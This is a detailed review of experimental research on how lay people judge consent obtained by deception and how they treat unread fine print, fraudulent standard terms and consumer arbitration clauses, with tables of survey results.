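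Sommers then gave all five stories to a nationally representative sample and found no significant difference between the settings among the 231 people who passed an attention check. Old attitudes to women can't explain why people think that deceived house buyers consented, yet scholars have mostly blamed those attitudes for the law's tolerance of some lies, which they treat as a peculiarity of rape law.

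People disagreed about some of the stories. In the story of Marvin's operation, 35% of participants gave his consent the maximum score, but about a third rated it at or below the midpoint. When a man lied about having HIV, opinion split roughly evenly, and whether he passed on the virus made no detectable difference.

A bigger limitation is that none of the experiments includes a version in which someone hears the truth and agrees. If Marvin's insurance had covered the operation, people would presumably have rated his consent at close to 100, which would mean the lie lowered the rating by about a third. The results support Sommers's claim that most people think a person can consent despite being lied to, but they do not show that lies make little difference.

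For contracts, lay opinion may also be closer to the law than it appears. A buyer who reasonably relied on a seller's lie can cancel the contract, but it stands unless the buyer cancels. Lawyers call such a contract voidable. Someone could therefore say that the Joneses consented to buy the house and also that they can have their money back, but Sommers asked only about consent.

### More than saying yes

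People might have a thin concept of consent, on which anyone who says yes consents. This would explain why they think Marvin and the Joneses consented. It would also mean that we can learn little about morality or law from their answers.

People do not treat every agreement as consent. Sommers compared a lie with a threat that people in an earlier survey had rated as about equally wrong. Some of the 111 participants read about a woman who refuses to sleep with married men, and a man who lies to her about being married. The others read about a man who threatens to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. Both women agree. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. In a follow-up with 151 people, participants also saw less consent when the man had got the woman so drunk that she could hardly stand.

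Their judgments about consent also affected what they thought the deceiver deserved. In another experiment, 101 people read about Sophia, who is having surgery on one ankle. Her surgeon offers to correct a bunion on her other foot at the same time, and she tells him she wants this only if her insurance will pay. Her insurance won't pay. In one version he tells her this and she refuses, while in the other he lies and she agrees. He corrects the bunion in both versions.

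People who read that the surgeon had lied to Sophia rated her consent at 42 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 when she had refused. They were also less inclined to punish him for operating on her against her wishes (5.0 out of 7, compared with 6.2). They therefore gave some weight to the consent he got by lying, though they still wanted to punish him. When asked to decide as jurors, 60% said he had committed battery (touching someone without their authorisation), compared with 69% when Sophia had refused, a difference that could be due to chance.

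Sommers counts Sophia's operation among those that people judged consensual, but its average of 42 is below the midpoint. It is also much lower than Marvin's 67, although the lie was almost the same, possibly because Sophia told her surgeon she would refuse if she had to pay, whereas Marvin's story doesn't mention him telling anyone. People may have understood Sophia to be agreeing only to an operation that her insurance covered. If so, lay people may be less likely to think a deceived customer consented if she had stated her condition aloud. But the woman who refused to sleep with married men had also made her condition clear, and most people still thought she had consented.

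### Blame and validity

Many participants commented that the deceived person should have been more careful. One wrote that Marvin should have asked the insurance company himself. By saying that he consented, these participants may partly have meant that he had only himself to blame.

Sommers replies that participants could just as easily have blamed the woman in the blackmail story for sharing her secret, but they mostly said she had not consented. This reply is not entirely convincing, because people can check whether a statement is true before they agree, but checking doesn't help against a threat.

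A further experiment, with 152 people, provides better evidence. In one story, a woman wakes up next to the identical twin of the man she has been seeing, mistakes him for his brother and agrees to have sex. Her consent got an average rating of 26, compared with 46 when a man lied about having HIV and 79 when he lied about being married. Sommers points out that the woman might have found out about the twin by talking to him, whereas HIV test results are confidential. If people were mainly judging carelessness, they should have rated her consent higher than that of the woman whose partner had HIV. The story is also evidence against the idea that consent only means wanting something at the time, because she did want to have sex with the man she thought was there.

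Steve's story is also evidence that blame doesn't explain why people judged the lies differently, since the contract he signed would have revealed either one. Blame might still help explain why people were so inclined to see consent after the lies about termites and insurance.

Participants' judgments about consent do not seem to have expressed general disapproval of the liar either. They rated the man who lied about being married 85 out of 100 for wrongness and 13 for likeability, yet most thought the woman had consented. In a story about a police search, judgments about consent did not differ significantly according to whether the officers found child pornography or an illegal recording of a musical, although participants thought much worse of the man with the pornography.

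Participants may instead have been judging whether the agreement was valid, meaning that it changed what the other person was allowed to do. The ratings of Sophia's surgeon fit this explanation, because his operation seemed less wrong when she had said yes. But validity can mean several things in contract law, and these experiments don't separate them. To learn whether people think a lie makes a contract voidable, researchers would have to ask whether the Joneses can cancel theirs.

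### Capable people who decide badly

A lie interferes with a person's decision but leaves their ability to make decisions intact. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) used stories without any lies to investigate whether people care about the decision itself or the ability to make decisions. They gave 364 people one of three versions of a story about surgery, sex or letting the police into a home.

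In the surgery story, Marvin's doctor offers him an operation and he agrees to it. In one version, Marvin is an intelligent adult who carefully considers the pros and cons and what he really wants. In the second, he is just as capable but agrees without thinking about any of this. In the third, he is incapable of thinking it through.

Participants were less likely to regard Marvin's consent as valid when he was incapable of making a proper decision. But if he was capable, it made no difference whether he thought about it. The researchers found the same in a second study, in which the person either lacked a more specific ability or had it but didn't use it. Participants were no less likely to regard consent as valid when the decision was irrational and went against what the person really wanted, as long as the person could have decided better. This would surprise many philosophers, who value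 consent because it lets people act on their own reasons.

A third study found that people's judgments about whether a deceived person had consented affected what they thought about the rights and duties of third parties, even when the act itself was immoral. This is further evidence that people use the word "consent" to mean something with moral consequences.

The importance of capacity may help explain why people think many deceived people have still consented. The Joneses are competent adults who could weigh up a house purchase, even though the owner gave them false information. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because the woman deceived by the twin and the woman facing blackmail were just as capable, and most people thought neither had consented. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers deliberately left out interference by other people, so their results do not conflict with these judgments.

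They did not test a contract, but someone who signs a form without reading it is much like the version of Marvin who says yes without thinking. If people judge contracts the same way, her carelessness will not make them doubt that she consented.

### Two senses of consent

People may use the word "consent" in two senses, one for agreeing to something and the other for an agreement that has moral force. They could then say that Marvin consented while believing that his agreement lacked moral force. This might explain why the ratings of his operation varied so much, although people who all used the word in the same way could also have disagreed about whether he consented.

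In the experiment that compared a lie with a threat, Sommers also asked about the woman's choice in other words:

| Did she ... | After the lie (0 to 100) | After the threat (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Let him have sex with her? | 83 | 57 |
| Give him permission? | 82 | 57 |
| Freely choose it? | 83 | 30 |
| Do it of her own free will? | 84 | 30 |

Responses to the threat show that people distinguish between agreeing and agreeing freely. They were fairly willing to say that the blackmailed woman had given permission, but not that she had acted of her own free will. They rated her consent at 31, almost the same as her free will. So when someone agrees but not freely, people seem to use "consent" to mean agreeing freely.

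The lie produced no such gap. People thought the deceived woman had acted of her own free will as much as they thought she had given permission, which is hard to explain if they believed she had consented only in a weak sense. But "free will" may have made them think mainly about force, since several participants commented that nobody had forced her. They might have answered differently if Sommers had asked whether the woman had knowingly agreed to what actually happened.

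The table also suggests a problem with the later research on capacity. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers measured valid consent with three statements, one of which was that the doctor had Marvin's "permission". If people say that even a blackmailed person gave permission, this statement may make them seem less demanding about consent than they are.

### What counts as essential

The evidence best fits the idea that people think someone consents only if she is capable of deciding, nobody has pressured her, and she knows what she is agreeing to. On this view, she needs to know only certain basic facts, even if she cares more about other facts. Sommers objects that this defeats the purpose of consent, which is to let people live by their own priorities. Brett cared about teaching the students and didn't much mind which part of his body the professor examined, but participants decided for him that the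 body part was more important.

It is hard to say which facts are essential. If we call a lie essential because people think it destroys consent, we can't then explain that judgment by saying that the lie was essential. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), a chapter by Sommers in a handbook published in 2025, recognises this circularity and calls for a measure of an act's essence that does not depend on judgments about consent.

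Such a measure would have to account for the different ways people can describe the same act. Steve was ordering a bicycle, but he was also buying a toy for charity and collecting points for a trip. The salesperson's lie about the bicycle seems essential if the act is described as ordering a bicycle, but hardly matters if it is described as buying a toy for charity. The lie about the points is the essential one if the act is described as collecting points. Researchers could ask one group what Steve was doing when he placed the order and test whether their descriptions predict another group's judgments about his consent.

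The same problem arises with Dana, whose gym salesman told her she could cancel for free. If the question is whether she consented to join the gym, his lie was material, because she got the membership she expected and was wrong only about the cost of leaving, so people would probably say she consented. But if the question is whether she consented to the $300 fee, he lied about whether there was a fee at all, which looks more like essential deception. She also signed a form that mentions the fee, which may change people's answer.

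## Whether unread fine print binds

Dana could have found out about the $300 fee by reading page three of the form she signed, but most of the deceived people in Sommers's stories had no document they could have checked.

Fine print is the standard terms that one side writes and the other usually signs or clicks without reading. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, cites a count of 120,545 visits to online shops in which only 55 visitors opened the terms and conditions, typically for about half a minute. The law mostly holds people to terms they haven't read, and lay people seem to expect this. Many of them believe that signed written terms bind as written, however the company obtained the signature, a belief called lay contract formalism. It is less clear whether the people who hold this belief approve of the result.

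### Blaming people who don't read

Wilkinson-Ryan asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk about Kevin, who activates a new credit card without reading the contract that came with it. A month later he finds that the company charges $5 for paying the bill online, which is how he had planned to pay. Participants answered first about a contract of either two or 15 pages, and then about the other length. These are their first answers:

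| Statement | Agreed, 2 pages | Agreed, 15 pages |
|---|---|---|
| It is reasonable to expect Kevin to read the contract | 76% | 34% |
| Kevin consented to the fee | 86% | 82% |
| Companies should explain fees in some other way | 92% | 96% |
| Hidden fees like this should be banned | 82% | 88% |

Most people thought it unreasonable to expect Kevin to read 15 pages, but they were about as likely to say he had consented to the long contract as to the short one. They also blamed him about as much, at 5.28 out of seven for the long one and 5.48 for the short one. Once they had seen both versions, they blamed him only 0.78 points less for not reading the longer contract, though they rated it 2.31 points less reasonable to expect him to read it. This difference in blame appeared only when people could compare the two versions, whereas in the experiment about the strawberry farmer and the flood,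 a difference disappeared when they could compare the two stories.

Wilkinson-Ryan concludes that most people regard consent to fine print as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, yet hold the customer to both. The experiments support the second claim better than the first. Kevin's story compares a long form with a short one, and none of the paper's five experiments includes a negotiated contract. Wilkinson-Ryan cites an earlier study by Feldman and Teichman in which people thought breaking a clear term was equally wrong whether the parties had negotiated it or it came from a standard form.

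The answers about Kevin may also be less contradictory than they look. Someone can think both that nobody should have to read 15 pages and that a person who chooses not to is gambling. But on that view, whether Kevin consented should not depend on whether he loses the gamble. Wilkinson-Ryan tested this with 149 people and two stories. George's home insurance doesn't cover valuables unless he has told the company about them, and he owns baseball cards worth over $10,000 each. Jill's car warranty excludes vandalism. Some participants read only these facts, while others also learned that a neighbour's leak had ruined the cards and that somebody had scratched the car with a key.

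People were more likely to say that George and Jill had consented to the terms once the terms had hurt them. Jill's average rating rose from 4.66 to 5.55. George's rose from 4.80 to 5.20, which could just barely be chance. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people want to believe the marketplace is fair, so they look for a reason the victim deserved the loss. The loss may also have drawn attention to the term and to the fact that Jill could have read it.

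People also think they read contracts more carefully than others do. In a third experiment, 120 people said they would read 65% of a three-page credit card contract at least closely enough to get the gist, but that the average consumer would read 33%. This belief could make it easier to blame Kevin, although the experiment did not test whether it does.

Blame for the effects of unread terms can shift slightly from the customer to the company. In one study, 212 participants read about Ben, who starts getting junk mail because an online shop has passed on his address, as allowed by a privacy policy he hadn't read. Participants who were told that this was the shop's default policy rated Ben about half a point more to blame than the shop. Those told that the shop had recently changed its policy rated the shop 0.3 points more to blame than Ben, probably because the change made the policy look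 like the shop's choice.

In the last experiment, some of the 123 participants first estimated how many disclosures an average person sees in a day. Their median guess was ten. They agreed slightly less than the other participants that reading was the customer's responsibility, by 0.2 to 0.33 points depending on the story. Only one of those differences was clearly larger than chance would explain.

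### The same policy inside and outside a contract

In *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (2017), Wilkinson-Ryan asked people in a laboratory about harsh consumer policies that a court might well refuse to enforce. One group read that the policy was a standard term in a form contract, and the other that it was a company policy available on the firm's website. People who read that the policy was in the contract were more likely to think it legally enforceable and morally defensible, and less likely to object to it. The result was the same in a second sample, drawn from the general population.

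People found a harsh policy easier to defend when it was in the contract than when it was only on a website. Part of this difference makes legal sense, because customers have not obviously agreed to something that is only on a website. But putting a policy in the contract does not make it less harsh.

How easily the customer could have found the term seems to matter much less. In another comparison from the same work, some participants read about a traveller who read a short contract containing an unfair term at a car rental counter. Others read that the term was in a packet of papers the company handed over after the traveller signed. Both groups thought the term was fair and enforceable. So a company may gain from putting a harsh policy in its contract even if no customer sees it until there is a dispute.

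### The loan with no fees

None of these companies had told the customer anything false. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, studied what happens when fine print contradicts a lie told to the customer. They based their main story on a 2015 case that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, brought against a car loan company.

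William is buying a car, and a salesperson offers him a five-year payment plan. The salesperson says it will let him pay off the loan "without incurring any fees" and shows him a flyer for "Frank's No Fee Financing". William signs without reading. He then notices that each payment includes a $2.99 fee, which will add up to several hundred dollars, more than the plan saves him. The terms and conditions he signed allow the charge, but he would not have joined the plan if he had known about it.

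The researchers put this to 57 people on Mechanical Turk and 57 legally trained people recruited at Harvard and Yale law school reunions. About three in five of the legally trained group were still students.

| Statement | Lay average (1 to 7) | Lay people who agreed | Legally trained average (1 to 7) | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 5.65 | 84% | 4.35 | 51% |
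| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 62% | 3.51 | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 3.26 | 32% | 2.79 | 21% |

Lay people were much more confident than the legally trained group that William would lose in court, and more likely to say that he had consented. Most people in both groups thought it unfair to make him pay, and the groups did not differ reliably on this. Many lay people therefore expect the law to produce a result they think is unfair.

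Furth-Matzkin and Sommers treat the lay prediction as a mistake. Fraud usually lets a buyer cancel, and every American state has a statute against deceptive business practices, many of which do not require proof that the seller lied on purpose. The Restatement of Consumer Contracts also makes a standard term unenforceable if it contradicts an important promise made before the sale. But half of the legally trained group also expected William to lose. Lay people may be too pessimistic about his chances, but courts do sometimes rule as they expect. In a 2005 case, a federal appeals court held two borrowers to a five-year penalty for early repayment, although a loan officer had told them it would last two years. The court said they should have read the agreement.

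Other participants read that William's contract did not mention the fee. Both lay and legally trained people were less inclined to think he had to pay in this version. Lay people saw the agreement as more binding overall, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how much the clause affected the two groups.

### Taking away the lie

To learn whether the lie made any difference, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers ran another experiment in which 151 people each read three stories. The stories were about a car loan, a mortgage, and a phone plan that was advertised as unlimited but covered only 1,000 minutes a month. For one group, the seller lied and the contract allowed the charge. For another, the contract allowed the charge but the seller had not mentioned it. For the third, the seller lied and the contract did not mention the charge.

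| Average rating (1 to 7) | Lie and clause | Clause only | Lie only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court would make the customer pay | 6.12 | 5.81 | 3.55 |
| The customer consented | 4.98 | 4.98 | 2.48 |
| The customer had fair notice | 4.30 | 4.31 | 2.00 |
| It is fair to make the customer pay | 4.30 | 4.12 | 1.81 |
| The customer reasonably assumed there would be no charge | 4.56 | 4.06 | 5.88 |

Removing the clause changed people's views of the court, consent, notice and fairness by more than two points each, while removing the lie made no detectable difference to any of them. People thought it more reasonable to assume there was no charge if the seller had said so, but this did not lead them to excuse the customer from paying.

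The effect of removing the clause is not very surprising, since even a strict textualist would object to a company charging a fee its contract doesn't mention. The lie's lack of effect is more surprising, and it is the best evidence that lay contract formalism extends to contracts obtained by fraud. It also goes further than Sommers's findings on consent. Her participants often saw consent after a lie, but they never judged the same agreement without the lie for comparison.

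### Who would complain

Sellers have less reason to lie if their victims sue, complain or warn others. Some scholars have argued that fine print is harmless because nobody reads it, and that a company which cheats its customers will lose its reputation. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers tested this by asking 100 people what they would do if they were Jennifer, who joins a similar payment plan. A salesperson has told her that the plan saves money, but it takes $2.99 from her bank account every two weeks, which will add up to at least $350 over five years. Leaving early would cost her $200.

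People answered in their own words, and three assistants who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the answers into groups. Some answers fit more than one group.

| What people said they would do | Contract allows the fee | Contract does not mention the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Put up with it | 73% | 15% |
| Take legal action | 10% | 57% |
| Complain to the company or take other non-legal action | 8% | 32% |
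| Damage the company's reputation | 10% | 13% |

The lie was the same in both versions, but one sentence in a contract Jennifer had not read was enough to make most people give up on suing. The small sum was probably not the only reason, since it was the same for the people who wanted to sue.

In this experiment, 10% of participants would have told others what happened when the contract allowed the fee, and 13% when it did not, a difference of about one person. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers go further than these figures when they write, in the article's published version, that fine print discourages people from damaging a company's reputation in this way. Few people planned to warn others in either case, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reputation to keep sellers honest, but the fine print does not seem to be the cause.

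The lie also affected what people would do more than it affected their ratings. In the experiment with three stories, 52% of people would have taken some action over the phone plan when the advertisement called it unlimited but the fine print limited it, compared with 25% when there was fine print but no false advertisement. The lie raised the share who mentioned legal action from 10% to 32%. Differences that large would rarely arise by chance. For the car loan and the mortgage, the lie made almost no difference to how many people would act.

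Proof may explain the difference, since the phone company had put its promise in an advertisement, whereas the car salesperson and the loan officer had only spoken. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers argue that worries about proof cannot fully explain their results, because people thought the customer was just as bound when the promise was in writing. That is true of the ratings, but a customer who feels bound may still complain if she can show somebody the advertisement. Only one of the stories had a written promise, so something else about phone plans could also explain the difference.

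### Telling people about the law

If people give up because they expect to lose, telling them about the law should help. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers recruited 300 people from Prolific, another online platform, and gave them William's story again. One group also read that, in William's state, a person may be able to get out of a contract after relying on a seller's deceptive statement, even if the written terms contradict it. These are the averages for the 276 people who passed the researchers' checks:

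| Average rating (1 to 7) | Clause | Clause, and told about the law | No clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would take this to court | 3.81 | 5.05 | 5.51 |
| A court would make William pay | 5.25 | 3.29 | 2.77 |
| William consented to the fees | 4.15 | 3.53 | 1.78 |
| It is fair to make him pay | 3.15 | 2.32 | 1.64 |

Based on the figures in the table, learning that William might win undid about 80% of the clause's effect on what people expected from a court, and more than 70% of its effect on their willingness to sue. It undid a little over half of the effect on judgments of fairness, but only about a quarter of the effect on whether they thought William had consented.

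Ignorance of the law does not seem to be the whole problem. Of the people who read about the clause and were told nothing about the law, 62% said that someone in William's state could probably get out of a contract because of a deceptive statement, even if the written terms contradicted it. Yet the group as a whole expected a court to make William pay. They may have known that such a rule could exist without expecting it to help him, or they may have got the idea from the question.

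In a review for Jotwell, Ben-Shahar praises the experiments but calls educating consumers superfluous. Real customers already face more disclosures than they can read, and nobody will give them a paragraph about fraud law when they discover a fee. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers concede that the effect would probably be weaker outside an experiment. They want public agencies to do most of the fraud policing, although these agencies often rely on complaints to detect it.

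### What people do after they have signed

Almost all of this evidence comes from people imagining what they would do, and the smartphone search experiment showed how badly people can misjudge that. If they overestimate their willingness to complain, even fewer would do so in real life. There is less evidence on actual behaviour, but some of it supports the same conclusion.

For more than two decades, the American company Vertrue sold club memberships over the phone with a "risk-free" trial, then kept charging customers who didn't cancel in time. The details were in the fine print. A court eventually ordered it to pay nearly $30 million to over 500,000 people. That is about $60 each, so many may have thought the sum too small to fight over, and others may never have noticed the charges.

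Fine print can also discourage people from using rights that a contract cannot take away. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite a 1997 study by Stolle and Slain on clauses that waive customers' right to sue if they are injured. The study found that people were reluctant to bring a good claim when their contract contained such a clause, even though courts may not enforce it. Similarly, Mueller found in 1970 that many tenants assumed terms in their leases were enforceable when courts had already held such terms void.

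In later work on home rentals, Furth-Matzkin argued that tenants who don't know the law are likely to give up valid claims because of terms like these. A landlord risks little by including one, because most tenants will never challenge it in court, and if a court does strike it out, the rest of the lease usually stays in force.

In *Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance* (2012), Eigen tested a real agreement rather than an imagined one. People agreed to take an online survey, presumably expecting it to be short, but it had 480 questions and was deliberately tedious. They answered a surprising number before they quit, and more if something had prompted them to think of the arrangement as a contract. People who spent longer reading the terms also did more of what the terms required. That could be because reading makes people feel committed,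 or because conscientious people both read contracts and finish surveys.

### Advertisements with an asterisk

Many companies avoid outright lies and put an asterisk next to an attractive claim. Wilkinson-Ryan's *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (2025) reports a survey of 1,501 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population. Wilkinson-Ryan committed to the analysis in advance. Each participant read one of three stories:

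- Erin pays a $100 deposit on a refrigerator advertised for "only $499*" and then gets an email giving the price as $623.
- Ben buys car insurance that promises to "Cover Everything!*" and discovers that it excludes broken windows.
- Dan opens a "No Fee Checking Account!*" and pays a $9 monthly fee because he has less than $500 in it.

Half of the participants saw specific small print under the advertisement, such as "Minimum balance required". The other half saw vague small print, such as "Terms and conditions apply". The table shows the share of the second group who agreed with each statement.

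| Statement | Refrigerator | Insurance | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement is misleading | 89% | 69% | 85% |
| State law should prohibit it | 88% | 70% | 79% |
| The customer is to blame | 46% | 56% | 61% |
| The customer agreed, whether or not they read the small print | 39% | 80% | 79% |
| Legally, the customer should be able to get the deposit back or cancel | 62% | 34% | 25% |

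When the small print was specific, fewer people found the insurance advertisement misleading (50%) and more blamed Ben (70%). Specific small print made less difference in the other two stories, except that 52% then thought Erin had agreed to the higher price.

People notice when a company misleads them, and large majorities would ban the practice, just as most people who read about Kevin wanted to ban hidden fees. But they are much less willing to let a customer who has already been misled out of the contract. In the bank story, 79% would prohibit the advertisement and 25% would let Dan cancel. 85% agreed that the advertisement was misleading and 61% that Dan was to blame, so at least 45% must have thought both. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people may find a ban easier to support because it doesn't require them to excuse a careless buyer.

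Opinions also varied with age and politics. Older people found the advertisements less misleading and blamed the customer more, and liberals did the reverse.

Erin's story is the clearest exception to lay contract formalism, because most people who saw the vague version did not think she had agreed to pay $623. Wilkinson-Ryan wonders whether price is special, perhaps because people expect to know it from the start. That is possible, but Erin had also done less to commit herself than Dan, who had signed an enrolment agreement, or Ben, who already had his insurance. She had not signed anything or received the refrigerator, and she still owed most of the price. People in the earlier experiments on when a contract begins gave great weight to signing and paying, so those who read Erin's story may have thought her deal was not yet complete. A version in which she signs a form with the higher price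 on it would help separate these explanations.

### Approval, prediction and resignation

People who say that a customer is stuck with the fine print may think that the customer ought to be held to it, that a court would enforce it, or that fighting a company is hopeless whatever the law is. Researchers asked participants several questions that help distinguish these views.

Fairness ratings are the best measure of approval, and they are low in the car loan stories. Only 32% of lay people thought it fair to make William pay, and the average rating stayed below the midpoint whenever the researchers asked about him or Jennifer on their own. Ben-Shahar's summary that people "think this is how things should be" is too strong for those cases. It is more defensible for the set of stories that included the phone plan and the mortgage, where the average was slightly above the midpoint. The fine print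 made payment seem fairer in every experiment that tested its effect, but usually not fair enough for people to approve.

The evidence better supports the explanation that fine print deters people from suing because they expect a court to enforce it. Lay people agreed more strongly that a court would make the customer pay than that the customer had consented or that payment was fair. When they learned that the law might help, they became almost as willing to sue as they would have been without the clause. People who approved of the fee, or who thought all resistance was hopeless, would have had little reason to change their minds so much.

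Resignation is clearest in what people said they would do. When William's contract did not mention the fee, 30% said they would put up with it. With the clause, 65% said so, but this fell to 26% among people who had learned about the law. (The group sizes reported for these answers add up to more than the 300 people recruited, so the percentages may be slightly off.) Apparently, a quarter to a third of people would let the matter go however good their case was, and most of the extra resignation the clause caused seems to come from expecting to lose.

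Expecting to lose in court is only part of the explanation, because people can complain to a manager without a legal case. Yet far fewer people would have taken that kind of step in Jennifer's case when the contract allowed the fee. In William's case, the share who would act without taking legal action was 23% before people were told about the law and 16% after, presumably because some of the complainers now wanted to sue. People might also keep quiet because they are embarrassed at not having read the contract or feel they have no right to object.

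Questions about consent and blame are less useful for separating the three attitudes. "William consented" can mean he deserves to pay or just that he signed. The 2025 survey has a similar problem. It asked whether the customer "legally" "should" be able to cancel, which a participant could read as asking what the law is or what it ought to be. A clearer test would tell people that the customer is certain to win and that getting the money back takes one click. Anyone who still thought William should pay the fee would have to believe he owed it.

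## What people believe their contracts say

The people who judged William's car loan knew his contract allowed the fee because the story told them about the clause. Real customers mostly sign or click and then rely on what they imagine the terms are. Arbitration clauses are a good test of how accurate those beliefs are, because nearly everyone in America has agreed to one and their legal effect is fairly definite.

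In arbitration, a private decision-maker rather than a court settles a dispute. Suppose page four of Dana's gym form requires arbitration for any dispute about her membership. If the gym insisted on the clause, she could not take her $300 dispute to a judge or jury. Most such clauses also stop customers from joining a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint. The arbitrator's decision normally stands even if it rests on a mistake about the law. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, American courts generally have to enforce these clauses, on the theory that the customer consented to them.

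### Who has agreed to arbitration

Sommers (2024), in *What do consumers understand about predispute arbitration agreements?*, asked just over 1,070 American adults which of 16 products and services they used, including Netflix, Venmo and a mobile phone company. All 16 require arbitration in their standard terms, and 97% of respondents had an account with at least one. But only 17% said they had ever agreed to arbitrate disputes with a company, while 48% said they had not and 35% were unsure. Of the 455 people who said they had not, 451 had an account with at least one of the 16.

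Arbitration clauses hardly affect what people buy, and 93% of respondents had never chosen a product or service based on one. Sommers asked people whose choices had been unaffected why, and let them agree with more than one reason. Among Netflix customers, 62% had not known about the clause, 55% had not read the terms, 49% felt they had no choice but to accept them, and 32% had thought they could still sue.

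Sommers also showed everyone a 28-page Chase bank account agreement, with the bank's name removed, and asked them to read it as they normally would. They listed up to five things they remembered. Only 27 people mentioned arbitration, and another 22 mentioned something that may have come from that part of the contract. "Annual fee" came up 122 times, although the contract did not contain the term. Sommers took the question from an earlier survey that gave "annual fee" as an example of an answer. Some people may have copied it if Sommers kept the example.

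Few people read such documents outside surveys either. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. Other estimates are higher. Behavioural Insights Ltd, a British consultancy, gives a range from under 1% to about 20% for the share of people who open online terms or privacy policies. In the more recent survey by Sommers, people spent an average of 37 seconds on the page with the bank contract, or two minutes and 22 seconds including the extreme times she left out. Even the longer time is enough to read only about 710 words, and the arbitration section alone had more than 1,500.

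### Testing people on a contract they have just seen

Sovern, Greenberg and colleagues (2015), in *"Whimsy Little Contracts" with Unexpected Consequences*, showed 668 American adults a real seven-page credit card contract. They chose one whose arbitration clause was shorter and slightly easier to read than most. The clause was in bold type, with the main restrictions in italic capitals, and a sentence near the start of the contract urged customers to read it carefully. The researchers excluded 928 people who could not say afterwards what kind of document they had seen, so the rest may have been more attentive than typical customers.

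Sommers later adapted several of their questions for the bank contract. Both surveys asked what rights a customer would have under the contract in a dispute too large for a small claims court. The correct answer to each question in the table is no.

| Would you have the right to ... | Sovern and colleagues: yes | No | Don't know | Sommers: yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a court decide the dispute? | 49% | 14% | 37% | 56% | 16% | 28% |
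| Have a jury trial? | 34% | 18% | 48% | 48% | 22% | 31% |
| Join a class action? | 48% | 12% | 41% | 60% | 14% | 25% |

For every person who knew they didn't have these rights, between two and four thought they did. The credit card contract said outright that customers could not go to court, so this is a different problem from disagreement over an ambiguous word such as "pollution".

Sovern and colleagues scored eight questions, five about this contract and three about an imaginary one. A quarter of the answers were right, 37% were wrong and 38% were "I don't know". Of the 663 people, two got every question right and 117 got none right. The 12 lawyers and law students in the sample averaged only 54%.

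People who said they had read and understood the whole contract got 28% of the answers right and 57% wrong. Those who said they had read and understood little or none of it got 19% right and 26% wrong. The first group knew slightly more, but the main difference was that they were more willing to answer. Seeing the wording of an insurance policy had a similar effect on homeowners' confidence.

Sommers reports that only five of 946 people (0.5%) correctly answered all five of her main questions about the effects of arbitration. If everyone had guessed at random among the three answers to each question, about four people would be expected to get them all right. But the figure understates what people know about the most important points, because two of the questions were about appeals. Only 7% knew that they could not appeal to another arbitrator, but the mistake is understandable because some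 companies' clauses do allow such appeals. The separate answers about courts and class actions better show what people believe, and most of those were also wrong or unsure.

### The right to opt out

Some companies let new customers reject the arbitration clause and keep the account. Courts have sometimes treated this option as a sign that customers who didn't opt out had a real choice. The Chase contract allowed customers to opt out by calling the bank or seeing a banker within sixty days of opening the account.

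Only 18% of people in Sommers's survey knew that the contract let them opt out, while 49% thought it didn't. Sommers then told them that they could opt out and asked what steps the contract required, and 86% said they could not remember. Fourteen people gave a broadly correct answer, such as contacting the company, and three mentioned the sixty-day limit.

Respondents knew no more about their own accounts. About a fifth thought that at least one of their companies had let them opt out, but only two could name one that did and describe a step required to opt out. Venmo, a payment app, requires customers who want to opt out to mail a written notice within 30 days. Its terms have a bright blue link to the procedure, yet only 17% of Venmo users remembered having a choice, and none could describe the steps.

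Few customers opt out of arbitration. Sovern and colleagues cite court filings in which about 6,500 customers of the credit card company Discover had done so, roughly one in a thousand. The rate is probably this low because hardly anyone knows about the option, and the deadline usually passes before a customer has a dispute that would make them look for it. Indifference to arbitration is a less likely reason, since 68% of people in a 2012 survey of 603 bank account holders thought they should have a choice between arbitration and court. If customers don't know they can opt out, staying in is very weak evidence of consent.

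### Why people expect to keep their day in court

Most lay people thought a court would make someone pay a fee he hadn't read about. Yet only one person in seven thought a credit card contract would keep them out of court. If people believed that every term they signed was binding, they should have expected the term keeping them out of court to be binding too.

Some of the people surveyed by Sovern and colleagues didn't believe that a form contract could take away certain rights. One could not see how the company could block a class action "through a whimsy little contract". Another quoted the saying "You can't sign away your rights", and a third wrote, "I believe it is your American right to sue in larger court systems." In a blog post about the survey, Sovern calls it "obvious from the statistical data" that many people think this. The comments show that some people do, but the statistics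 are less clear, because someone who says they could go to court may not know that the contract has a clause preventing it.

Not knowing about the clause must explain a large share of the answers, since only about 3% of people mentioned anything to do with arbitration when they listed what they remembered. When the researchers asked directly whether the contract required arbitration, 43% said yes. But 61% of those who said yes also said they could have a court decide the dispute. Many had probably guessed there was an arbitration clause because the question suggested it. Others may not have known what arbitration is, or may have thought it was a step before court. One person expected a mediator to decide the dispute.

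People understand a short clause better. In a 1977 study by Jeffrey Davis, which Sovern and colleagues describe, shoppers read a credit contract for a refrigerator and a one-page warranty. The warranty required them to try arbitration before suing. More than 60% of those with a simplified credit contract understood this, as did nearly half of those with a longer one. However, they could still go to court after arbitration, so the correct answer may have matched what they already believed.

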